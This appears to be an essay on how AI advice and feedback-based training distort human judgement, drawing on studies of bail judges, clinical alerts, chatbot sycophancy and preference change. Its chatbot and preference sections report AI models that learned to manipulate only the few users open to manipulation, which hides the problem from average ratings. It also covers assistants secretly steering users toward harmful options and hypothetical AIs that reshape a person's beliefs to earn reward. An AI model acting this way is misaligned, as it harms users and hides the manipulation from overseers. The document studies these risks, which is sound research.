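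An accurate prediction model can still lead to harmful decisions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes a treatment that helps patients with fast-growing tumours but not those with slow-growing ones. To avoid overtreatment, a hospital gives the treatment only to patients with good predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. The patients who would have benefited go untreated and die sooner. The survival gap between the groups widens, and the model still separates them well.

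Checking a model's accuracy after release can therefore make a helpful alert look worse and a harmful prognosis look reliable. To find out whether a model helps, a hospital has to compare how patients fare with and without it.

### Why agreement overstates a person's own judgement

Systems that learn from professionals' decisions have a similar problem, even if a human always makes the final decision. A judge who sees a high risk score may change her mind because she learns something new from it, as intended. But she may also follow the score because overruling it is uncomfortable.

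McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, describe this discomfort with a model of a judge who must jail or release a defendant before trial. Jailing someone who would have caused no trouble has a cost c₁. Releasing someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear has a cost c₂. If the judge thinks the risk of trouble is p, release costs p × c₂ on average and jail costs (1 − p) × c₁. She should therefore jail the defendant if p is above

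c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

Now suppose the system recommends jail. If she releases the defendant anyway and it goes wrong, she also suffers a personal cost Δ (delta), such as public blame or an audit. Her threshold falls to

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ).

With costs of 1 and 4 and a Δ of 5, the threshold falls from 20% to 10%. McLaughlin and Spiess call such preferences recommendation-dependent because the recommendation changes what the judge wants to do as well as what she believes.

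In a hypothetical example, a system recommends jailing 100 defendants. After considering the advice, the judge puts the risk of not returning to court above 20% for 50 of them, between 10% and 20% for 30, and below 10% for the other 20. She jails the first two groups, although she thinks release is the better choice for the 30 in the second. The log shows 80% agreement, and a system that learns from her decisions will treat all 80 as support for its advice. Outcome data can't correct this error because nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court.

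The discomfort also keeps the judge from using some of what she knows. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the judge and the algorithm each see a different number between 0 and 1, and the defendant causes trouble if the two add up to at least 1. If wrongly jailing and wrongly releasing are equally bad, a judge deciding alone is wrong 25% of the time. A jail-or-release recommendation from the algorithm reduces this to 12.5%. If she never overrules a recommendation to jail, she is wrong 18.75% of the time, so half the benefit is lost. They also prove that in other settings, any recommendation can lead to worse decisions than none.

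Evidence from real courts fits this theory. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to judges being less exposed to blame for a mistake if the algorithm recommended the same decision.

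*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. We would expect this if overruling the algorithm were riskier for them when voters are watching, though judges may simply want to look tough before an election.

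McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should less often give the recommendation that judges find hard to overrule, and should give none when its prediction is uncertain. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) tested a related idea in a hiring game. Participants knew which role an applicant was applying for, but only the algorithm had the applicant's personality type. They chose better when the recommendations focused on information the participants lacked than when the algorithm recommended whatever it predicted would be best. Withholding some recommendations would also give a system that learns from decisions some examples of what people do without its advice.

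### Errors that continue after the advice stops

A system could use those cases without advice as a baseline only if people judge them as they would have before they received any advice. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested this with an invented disease. Participants saw pictures of "tissue samples" made up of dark and light cells, and had to decide whether each sample was diseased based on which colour was more common. Some also saw a label from a supposed AI. The label was right for most samples but always wrong for those with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

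In one experiment, 199 people judged 60 samples with or without the AI, then everyone judged 25 more without it. In another, 197 people judged 40 samples with the AI and 40 without, in either order. The table shows how often they misjudged the kind of sample that the AI always mislabelled.

| Group | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| AI, then no AI (199-person experiment) | 35% | 18% |
| No AI in either part (199-person experiment) | 6% | 5% |
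| AI, then no AI (197-person experiment) | 37% | 33% |
| No AI, then AI (197-person experiment) | 7% | 37% |

People rarely misjudged the other samples, so the task was easy. The bias also spread to samples the AI had never labelled. The 199 participants judged five new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, and those who had worked with the AI gave the answer that matched its bias 2.91 times on average, compared with 2.15 for the others.

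Vicente and Matute had hoped that doing the task alone first would protect people, but it did not (last row of the table). Noticing the errors was not enough either, since about 81% of participants in that experiment said they had spotted mistakes in the AI's advice.

These errors lasted at least a few minutes, whereas people who trained an AI in the ultimatum game still refused more low offers days later. The participants also weren't treating real patients, but there is some evidence from real clinics. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a case study in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions.

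Their own 2026 experiments tested whether warnings help. In the first, with 175 students, they told some that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. The students told the error rate followed the bad advice less and picked up less of the bias. A general warning about AI errors also helped in a second experiment with 198 people. In a third, though, people who used the AI with a warning still made more errors than people who had no AI.

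Biases of this kind can grow if the system learns from the people it advises. Suppose doctors call ambiguous scans positive 55% of the time. A system that always gives the more likely answer will call all of them positive. If doctors then follow it on a fifth of these scans and otherwise judge as before, they will call 0.8 × 55% + 20% = 64% positive, and the next version will learn from more biased judgements. The psychologists Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot observed this kind of amplification in experiments where AI systems exaggerated a slight bias in people's judgements and then made the people who used them more biased.

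### Chat assistants that learn from ratings

Chat assistants give advice and can also learn from users' feedback on it. If a user asks whether to quit her job, gets an encouraging answer and presses thumbs-up, she is rating the advice after it has influenced her. Her rating shows that she liked the answer, but not what she would have decided alone or whether she will be glad of the decision in a year.

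User ratings can reward flattery, as OpenAI's over-agreeable ChatGPT update of April 2025 showed. The company blamed the problem partly on such ratings. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and their co-authors trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and treat everyone else normally, which would make the problem hard to notice in averages across all users.

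People do not reliably give lower ratings to an assistant that steers them towards a bad choice. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed hypothetical decisions with an assistant, which in some cases had secret instructions to promote a harmful option. In emotional dilemmas, such as a conflict with another person, 42.3% of decisions moved to a harmful option after a conversation with the basic manipulative assistant, compared with 12.8% after one with a neutral assistant. Yet 86.4% of users found the manipulative assistant helpful, compared with 87.1% for the neutral one, so a developer who looked only at these ratings would see hardly any difference.

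Ordinary assistants have no such instructions, and their flattery may do less harm than people fear. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and estimating taxes. For each task, participants said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions alone and others after talking for about three minutes to a chatbot that used one of two OpenAI models.

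Of the considerations the chatbot raised, 62% supported the participant's side. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about one standard deviation apart. But the conversations narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, though most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to widen. The gap probably narrowed because the chatbot also supplied useful facts and counterarguments, and because users allowed for its flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot made people slightly more accurate.

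When the researchers told the chatbot to be more supportive, the share of considerations on the participant's side rose to 77% and the gap no longer narrowed significantly. Flattery therefore influences decisions, but even the more supportive chatbot left people no further apart than they would have been without one.

Users rated the more supportive chatbot very slightly less useful (by 0.07 points) and less enjoyable (by 0.03 points). Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend towards more flattery since 2024. All the models gave more support than opposition, so users may already be getting about as much agreement as they want.

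This seems to conflict with OpenAI's experience, but the difference in setting may explain why. Someone estimating a tax bill has a reason to want the truth, while someone who writes to ChatGPT in anger may want support. A thumbs-up that a user chooses to give may also differ from a rating that an experiment requests from everyone.

Convergence also changes the choices a system learns from. If a chatbot persuades someone to give a stranger less than she was inclined to, her choice reflects both her own preference and the chatbot's arguments, even if she is happy with the result.

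### Recording the judgement and the advice

Asking people what they think before they see the advice, as Conlon and Schwardmann did, is an easy way to separate their own judgment from the advice's influence. In the bail example, the judge would enter "release" or "jail", see the recommendation, and then decide. The system could learn from her first answer, and the court could see how often the advice changed her mind.

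The system that gives the advice should not see the first answer. In the chatbot experiment, the suggested opening message showed the chatbot which way the participant was leaning, which gave it a view to agree with. A busy judge may also give a careless first answer if she knows that advice is coming, and a doctor may have no time to give one in an emergency. After months of working with a system, people may repeat its errors in their first answers, as Vicente and Matute's participants did. In the worked medical example, recording the doctor's first opinion would not help, because the treatment has changed what happens to the patient.

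Vaid and his co-authors conclude that hospitals may have to record the use of a model if prediction is to remain possible. The record needs to show which patients had an alert, when the doctor saw it and what the doctor did next. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), most of the proposed remedies rely on this information. The record should cover every model in the hospital, since one model can change the data for another.

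With a log, the hospital knows that its 20% comes from patients with alerts. It still can't work out the missing 40%, because every patient with the warning sign had an alert and there is nobody to compare them with.

### Withholding advice at random

The hospital could create a comparison group by withholding the alert from some patients at random. If it did this for 100 patients with the warning sign, about 40 would deteriorate. The margin of error on this estimate of the risk would be about 10 percentage points, just small enough to show that the risk is above the alert threshold of 30%. But about 20 of the 40 would deteriorate only because the hospital had withheld the alert.

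Withholding alerts from some patients is hard to justify once doctors know that the alerts work. Ansari and colleagues point out that doctors come to rely on a system as part of normal care, so patients without its output may be at a disadvantage. But *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that hospitals need up-to-date data from care given without the model to update it safely. Failing to collect that data also harms patients, because 20 more in every 100 deteriorate each time the alerts wrongly stop.

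The objection is much weaker before a system's release, when nobody knows whether it helps. Balcarcel and colleagues discuss trials that randomly assign whole hospitals or wards to use a model or not. These trials are expensive and can take years, and the model may be out of date by the time they end. When little is at stake, as with a chatbot's advice on which coffee to buy, a company could withhold advice at random without much concern.

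Hospitals can also learn by comparing patients just above and below the alert threshold. Patients with a predicted risk of 31% get an alert, while otherwise similar patients at 29% do not. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) develops this method for models that change over time. If the threshold moves from 10% to 15%, for example, patients with a 12% risk get treatment at first but not later, which gives the hospital another comparison. Nobody has to withhold an alert on purpose, but the method needs more patients than a randomised trial because only those near the threshold count. Hospitals would learn little from it about the patients in the worked example, whose 40% risk is well above the threshold.

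### Estimating what would have happened without treatment

If the hospital knows how well the treatment works, it can calculate the missing figure. Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that adds the cases a model's alerts prevented to those that still occurred. In the worked example, the alerts led to 100 extra treatments, each lowering the patient's risk by 20 percentage points. The treatments therefore prevented 20 cases, and adding the 20 that still occurred gives the correct total of 40. In the paper's simulations, the corrected measures of accuracy closely followed the true ones.

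The result depends on the estimate of the treatment's effect. If the hospital believed that treatment lowered the risk by only 5 points, it would put the untreated risk at 25%, below the threshold, and the alerts would stop. Ordinary records make such mistakes easy because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients. Suppose half of the treated patients deteriorate and only a fifth of the untreated ones do. A model that simply includes treatment among its inputs may estimate that treatment raises the risk, when the treated patients were at higher risk to begin with.

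Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment, ideally using data from randomised trials. Such a model would give the doctor two risks for the patients in the example, 40% without treatment and 20% with it. Retraining it on the treated patients would update the 20% but not the 40%. If medicine improved and the untreated risk fell, the hospital would not notice until some patients went without treatment.

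## Which preferences a system should serve

A system that learns what people want has no correct answer to learn until somebody decides which of their preferences counts, whereas a patient's risk without treatment is a fact even if a hospital can't measure it. The choice of preference affects the third premise of the argument for correcting the training shift, which is that the choices people make to train an AI differ from what they want. The premise is true by definition if "want" refers to the baseline preference, but could be false if "want" refers to what people would endorse on reflection.

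### The case for trusting what people teach

Treiman and colleagues warn in their abstract that behaviour during training doesn't necessarily match baseline preferences. But in their conclusion they write that "individuals will train AI based on their preferences", and that these participants preferred to make the AI fair.

On the second reading, correcting for the shift discards the better evidence. Someone who accepts $2 when no AI is learning from her shows only that she prefers $2 to nothing in that round. When she knows that an AI will learn from her answer, she has a reason to think about how it should treat people in general, much as a voter thinks about a law, and she gives up money to support the rule she believes in. Participants did this even when only strangers would meet the AI. In the later experiment on consent, the people whose choices shifted were the better informed ones,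 who had read how their data would be used. Baseline behaviour includes what people do when they are tired, tempted or not paying attention, and it isn't obvious why a system should be designed to serve it.

A correction could then do harm. Ana, the invented responder, turns down $3 so that an AI will learn not to make low offers. If the company's correction filtered out her refusal, the AI would keep making low offers.

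However, refusing $2 in the 2023 experiments cost a trainer less than half a cent on average. If an AI that learned from such refusals advises someone to turn down $20 out of $100, that person loses $20 to uphold a principle that cost the trainer almost nothing. This objection has limits, since jurors don't bear the consequences of their verdicts either, and we trust them partly for that reason. It also doesn't apply to a listener who skips a song to teach a music service, because she misses the song herself.

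Trainers may also disagree about what is fair. If 60 out of 100 trainers want equal splits and the other 40 would rather take $3 than risk getting nothing, an AI that follows the majority will refuse $3 on everyone's behalf. The 60 may sincerely want equal splits, but that doesn't give them authority over the other 40. Treiman and colleagues mention a harder case, predicting reoffending, where people disagree about which factors an algorithm should prioritise to be fair.

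The St. Louis team's later work on intuition suggests that some trainers may have refused low offers out of irritation, though it doesn't rule out that they were deliberately teaching the AI. A hasty lesson is no better evidence of someone's values than a hasty choice at baseline.

These replies limit how a system should use what people teach it, but the teaching is still useful. The change in people's choices when they train an AI is evidence of how they want an AI to behave. A system misuses that evidence when it predicts from it what they would choose for themselves, or imposes it on people who never taught the system anything.

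### Three standards and three cases

A system could serve a person's baseline preference, the preference they teach it, or the one they would endorse on reflection. The table compares these standards in three cases. In the third, an invented doctor wants diagnostic software to agree with her, so she calls more borderline scans diseased when she knows that it is learning.

| Case | Baseline | Taught | Endorsed on reflection |
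|---|---|---|---|
| Ana receives an offer of $3 out of $10 | Accept | Refuse | Could be either |
| A listener enjoys a song but doesn't want it repeated | Play it, or skip it out of habit | Skip it | Hear it about once a month |
| A doctor reads 100 borderline scans, 50 of them from patients with the disease | Call 60 diseased | Call 75 diseased | Find the 50 |

For the unfair split, the right standard depends on what the AI does. If it advises Ana when no AI is learning from her, it will advise her better by following her baseline preference, because refusing would cost her $3 and teach no AI anything. If it makes offers to other people, it can use baseline preferences to work out how little they will accept, and an AI built to maximise its own earnings will offer them as little as it can. What Ana and others teach an AI through their choices is then relevant, although the people who will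 receive the offers should have a say too. On reflection, Ana might decide to take the money or to refuse $3 everywhere, and a developer can't know which without asking her.

In the song example, the listener wants to hear the song once a month. Only the reflective standard gives her this, because she can't express that preference by playing or skipping the song, though she could state it in ordinary words.

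The doctor is the clearest case against serving the preferences people teach a system. Treiman and colleagues worry that doctors who train an AI to validate their diagnoses would become less open to contrary evidence. If the 75 scans the doctor marks positive include all 50 patients with the disease, software that copies her will label 25 healthy people as ill. Copying her baseline choices instead would reduce this to 10, which is still too many. On reflection, she would presumably want the software to be right, but neither set of choices shows which 50 patients are ill, so the developer needs test results or later outcomes. Even if she stood by her 75 after long reflection, the patients' interest in a correct diagnosis would outweigh her preference.

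The reflective standard works best for the song and the scans, but it is hard to say what counts as reflection. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, note that many fields define a person's idealised preferences as those they would have with full information, enough time and no pressure. Choosing these conditions already involves a preference about which states of mind to trust. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and they could reasonably reject calm, informed reflection as the test.

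A system can also influence the reflection itself. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and distances herself from her relatives. But the app may have chosen the posts because of her neighbourhood. If so, Farah has thought carefully about herself, but started from a false belief about why she saw them. Brown also thinks recommendations can help people understand themselves, provided the service explains them.

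### The inversion problem

Even with an agreed definition of reflection, a company usually has only behaviour to learn from. Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, compare inferring what people value from their behaviour to using sonar. A submarine's crew records how long sound takes to return, and needs physics to turn those times into distances. A company similarly needs psychology to work out what people value from what they do.

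One of their examples is a smart pantry that reorders whatever its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and used to keep only a few small bags at home. When the bags disappear, the pantry orders larger ones. It predicts consumption well, but the owner ends up eating more Doritos than they want to.

This problem doesn't depend on the training shift, since the owner would eat the Doritos whether or not a system was learning from that choice. A comparison group unaware of the learning would therefore not solve it. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) likewise argue in *Human bias in algorithm design* that algorithms trained on behaviour fail to reflect preferences when psychological biases affect decisions.

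Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the problem a mathematical form. They divide a user into an impulsive side and a forward-looking side, and treat the second side's judgement as what the user actually wants. After each video, the forward-looking side stays interested with probability *q*. While it is interested, a video is worth *v* on average. Watching any video also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have done. Each video has a probability *p* of tempting the impulsive side into watching another, even after the other side has had enough. If the user opens the app at all, the average number of videos per visit is

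1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p),

and the visit's average value to the user is

(v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p).

The next table sets *v* to 1.5 and *W* to 1.

| Change to the service | q | p | Videos watched | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Videos hold the user's real interest for longer | 0.86 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Videos are more tempting | 0.80 | 0.67 | 7 | 0.5 |

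A company that records only the length of visits sees the same increase from five videos to seven in both cases, although one change helps the user and the other takes away most of the benefit. If the company keeps making the videos more tempting, visits grow to about 7.5 videos, at which point they are worth nothing to the user. Beyond that, she stops opening the app. The model produces this result even though it assumes that the company cares only about its users' welfare.

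Professionals' decisions can also fall short of their best judgement. Kleinberg et al. cite research suggesting that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Software trained to copy their diagnoses learns these errors too, and its developers typically don't record how long each radiologist had been working. Training on test results instead doesn't always avoid the problem, because even a biopsy result is often a pathologist's judgement.

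A company can partly correct for impulse by comparing quick actions with slower ones. If people often click on a type of article but rarely finish it, the clicks are probably weak evidence of what they value. The company can also survey a small sample of users to learn which behaviour goes with satisfaction, then apply the result to everyone else. Neither method removes the influence of impulse completely. Finishing an article is more deliberate than clicking on it, but the company would still need a psychological model to estimate what a fully deliberate person would do.

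Brown is more sceptical about inferring reflective preferences from behaviour. Someone who stops at a video for twelve seconds may like such videos, hate them, or have looked away to talk to their spouse. Brown concludes that a service that wants to respect users' considered wishes almost has to ask users about them.

People who can't tell a system what they want have to show it by engaging less with what they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a platform that profits from long sessions. One example is someone who wants calm music while working but lets other music play for longer once it starts. If this person always engages, the platform has no incentive to recommend calm music, so a person who thinks ahead has to engage less with the other music. In this model, people's attempts to influence the algorithm reflect their considered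 preferences, and a company that corrected for those attempts would be left with behaviour driven by impulse. This supports the case for trusting what people teach a service, at least when they are teaching it what to recommend to them.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter to test how far engagement and stated preferences differ in practice. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all of these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

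Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the most recent tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations, p = 0.022), but they liked its political tweets less (by 0.18 standard deviations, p = 0.005). Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets users said they wanted to see.

The tweets the algorithm selected also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. After reading the algorithm's selection, people felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents.

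Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the same tweets, picking the ten that the user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. The drawback was that this came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets by the user's opponents. The feed contained less hostility towards the user's own side, but about as much towards the opponents as the algorithm's feed did.

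Kleinberg et al. describe an earlier audit of Facebook, in which the feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, although users said they valued those posts equally. Ranking posts by what users said they valued would have reduced that bias, whereas on Twitter it may have strengthened a political one. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their political side deliberately, in which case reflection would not remove the preference.

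Each user's third feed drew on only about 20 tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. With more to choose from, people might have welcomed polite posts from the other side. They also rated the tweets in a survey and never used the new feed. The algorithm influences the comparison with recent tweets too, because its past recommendations affect whom people follow.

The researchers also tried breaking ties between tweets a user liked equally by giving priority to those without hostility towards political opponents. This greatly reduced such hostility in the feed without increasing exposure to the user's own side. The standard for breaking ties doesn't come from the user. That may be justified when a feed affects how people treat each other, but somebody has to choose the standard and defend it.

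### When the system can change the preference

All three standards become harder to apply if the system can change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for fast food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and order a burger. If the assistant's goal is her future satisfaction, it may do best by soothing her worries about her health until she is happy with her diet. She would then be satisfied with a result that would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

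The researchers model such situations with what they call a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. Each step has a state of the world, *s*, and a state of mind, θ, which covers the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action can change both. An ordinary model has only one reward function, but this one has a reward function R_θ for each state of mind. R_θ scores each step as the person would judge it in that state, so the same person can score the same action differently at different times. When no course of action is best by all of these reward functions, the situation is "normatively ambiguous", and the designer has to decide which of the person's judgements count.

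In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Bob scores each step of seeing them at −100 before he believes them and +100 afterwards. If doing nothing scores 0 and the AI scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, three steps of conspiracy theories total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the AI converts him.

In a second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he became one. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he is unhappy throughout.

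Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converting Bob pays off after three steps |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converting Bob pays off at once, since his original view never counts |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | If Bob starts as a believer, the AI keeps him one; Derek becomes an unhappy poet |
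| Natural shifts reward | The one they would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on that path, and may still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how their preferences develop | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Still rewards clickbait, and the AI can't plan ahead |
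| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to pick it, and serving it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often allows nothing except inaction |

Several of these resemble existing methods. Training recommenders to maximise total clicks is close to real-time reward, and penalising induced preference shifts is close to natural shifts reward. Chat assistants that learn from ratings partly resemble final reward, because raters judge an answer after it has influenced them. This is consistent with the flattery that such training can produce. The reflective standard is a form of privileged reward.

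ParetoUD, the most cautious of the eight, stands for Pareto-unambiguous desirability. The AI may follow a plan only if the person would judge it at least as good as doing nothing from every state of mind they could reach. Among the plans that pass, it must choose one that no other plan beats by one judgement without being worse by another. A maths tutor could pass if pupils who hate maths and pupils who love it both think lessons are better than none. But music lessons that someone would find tedious now and treasure in ten years would fail, because the person would rather not have them now. In Bob's case, the AI can only do nothing.

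Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable, so the numbers don't show which kinds of influence are bad. If the example were about exercise instead of conspiracy theories, and the person hated it at first but later valued it, many people would want the AI to go ahead.

These examples prove that each objective can fail, not that it usually does. They also assume that the AI knows the person's possible states of mind and how they change, which no real system does. In one respect this makes the result stronger, because the difficulty remains even with that knowledge. Carroll and colleagues don't think this makes helpful AI impossible. Without a theory of what is optimal, people still help friends whose preferences change, and the researchers hope that AI systems can make similarly acceptable trade-offs.

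### Preferences about how preferences change

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these objectives give people no direct way to say how they want to be influenced. Franklin and colleagues had already proposed two ideas that could help. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wanting to care less about gossip. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences are changed. For example, someone might be glad to acquire a taste for jazz by listening to it with a friend, but object if a company produced the same taste through hidden promotion.

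Franklin and colleagues use this to separate permissible change, such as deliberate learning, from manipulation. They count influence as manipulation when it bypasses people's capacity to reflect, as subliminal messages and induced addiction do, partly because people then can't understand why they have the preferences they have. They add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, a music service shouldn't play opera all day just because a listener faintly wishes to like it.

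Asking about methods could sometimes resolve a disagreement about results. The original Bob and the believer disagree about conspiracy theories, but both might object to an AI that picks videos to change their minds. In Alice's case, it matters why she now wants the burger. If her doctor has told her that her health is fine, the assistant has good reason to follow her new request. If the assistant talked her out of her worries because that made her easier to satisfy, it has better reason to follow her earlier instruction.

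*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar distinction between legitimate and illegitimate changes in people's moral judgements. If someone's later answers reflect more thought, a developer could give them more weight. If the answers vary at random, the developer needs methods that are less sensitive to noise. By this test, the refusals that continued after training in the ultimatum game deserve more weight if they came from thinking about fairness than if they came from habit.

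In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) reply to Carroll and colleagues that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. They regard influence on preferences as normal and unavoidable, and want designers to limit it rather than try to eliminate it. In their proposal, an AI maximises its estimate of a person's well-being within several constraints. One limits the total conflict over time between the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. Another requires that the person, looking back at the end, wouldn't much prefer a different course.

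Neither constraint would protect Bob or Alice on its own. Bob the believer looks back with approval, which is the same problem the final-reward objective has. An assistant could also end the conflict between Alice's appetite and her concern for her health by weakening the concern. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want limits on manipulating people and distorting their beliefs, and most of the protection would have to come from these limits. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch without experiments, and someone still has to decide how much conflict, regret or influence is too much.

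Preferences about change can also be influenced. If a service gradually makes people comfortable with being steered, they will consent to it. Asking them before they start using the service avoids this, but holding them to their first answer forever would repeat the problem with initial reward. A reasonable compromise is to ask early, keep the answer, and ask again after a period without recommendations, though the X experiment suggests that some of the influence would remain.

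One user's consent is not enough when what the AI learns from that user affects other people. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from a single user to a population whose members differ and influence each other. An AI that learns from Ana to offer equal splits may change what other people regard as a normal offer, including people who would have been content with $3 and were never asked.
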